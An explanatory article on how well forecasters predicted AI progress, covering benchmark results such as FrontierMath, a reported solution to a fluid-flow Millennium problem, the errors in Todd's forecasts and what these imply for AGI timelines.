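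Todd expected faster progress than most other forecasters, but his forecasts for the first two tests were still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems, so the latest scores are not on exactly the test that people were forecasting. However, the score at the end of 2025 had already passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

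Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, adding another five points gives 15% the next year, but doubling again gives 20%, then 40% a year later. Growth has to slow as a score nears 100%, but forecasts made by adding points will be far too low before then.

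The largest error was in mathematics. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. A year earlier, according to VentureBeat, they had expected it to take 27 years, or until 2050. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, about the equations that describe fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the result, and doing so could take years, but Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

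Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

### From test scores to AGI dates

These results give a forecaster who relied on slow progress in test scores a good reason to choose an earlier date. How much earlier depends on what else AGI requires. Suppose someone in 2024 expected AGI in 18 years and then learned that scores were rising twice as fast as they had assumed. If the whole wait depended on the abilities the tests measure, it would fall to nine years. If 12 of the 18 years depended on those abilities and the other six on something else, such as better robots or sound judgement in long projects, the wait would fall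 to 12 years. If the other work took the full 18 years and happened in parallel, the wait would not change.

The same forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. High test scores have therefore not quickly led to the kind of change that defines transformative AI. This may be because tests leave out much of what makes a worker useful, or because businesses are still learning to use the new systems.

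The misses in the table are also not fully independent. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics and programming at about the same time, and better programming tools brought in much of the revenue. A forecaster who didn't anticipate this development would have been too low on nearly every row. The eighteen months of results may therefore provide only one or two independent pieces of evidence about how well each group forecasts. A group that always expected rapid change would have scored well in this period without any special insight.

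Nobody has shown that Todd's rule for correcting company leaders' short-term claims also works for their AGI dates. The rule comes from claims about the next few months, often about products already in development, whereas no company knows how to build AGI. If the rule did hold, AGI would take one to three times as long as Hassabis expects. His two to three years from late 2026 would become two to nine, and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

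Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Questions about how people use AI at work may help, since they are closer to most definitions of AGI than a mathematics test. According to Portfolio, the institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. If the 5.7% that Todd reports for the end of 2025 measures the same thing, reaching the experts' figure would take growth of about 26% a year. That growth would show that people use AI for more of their work, but not how much of the work AI could do without them.
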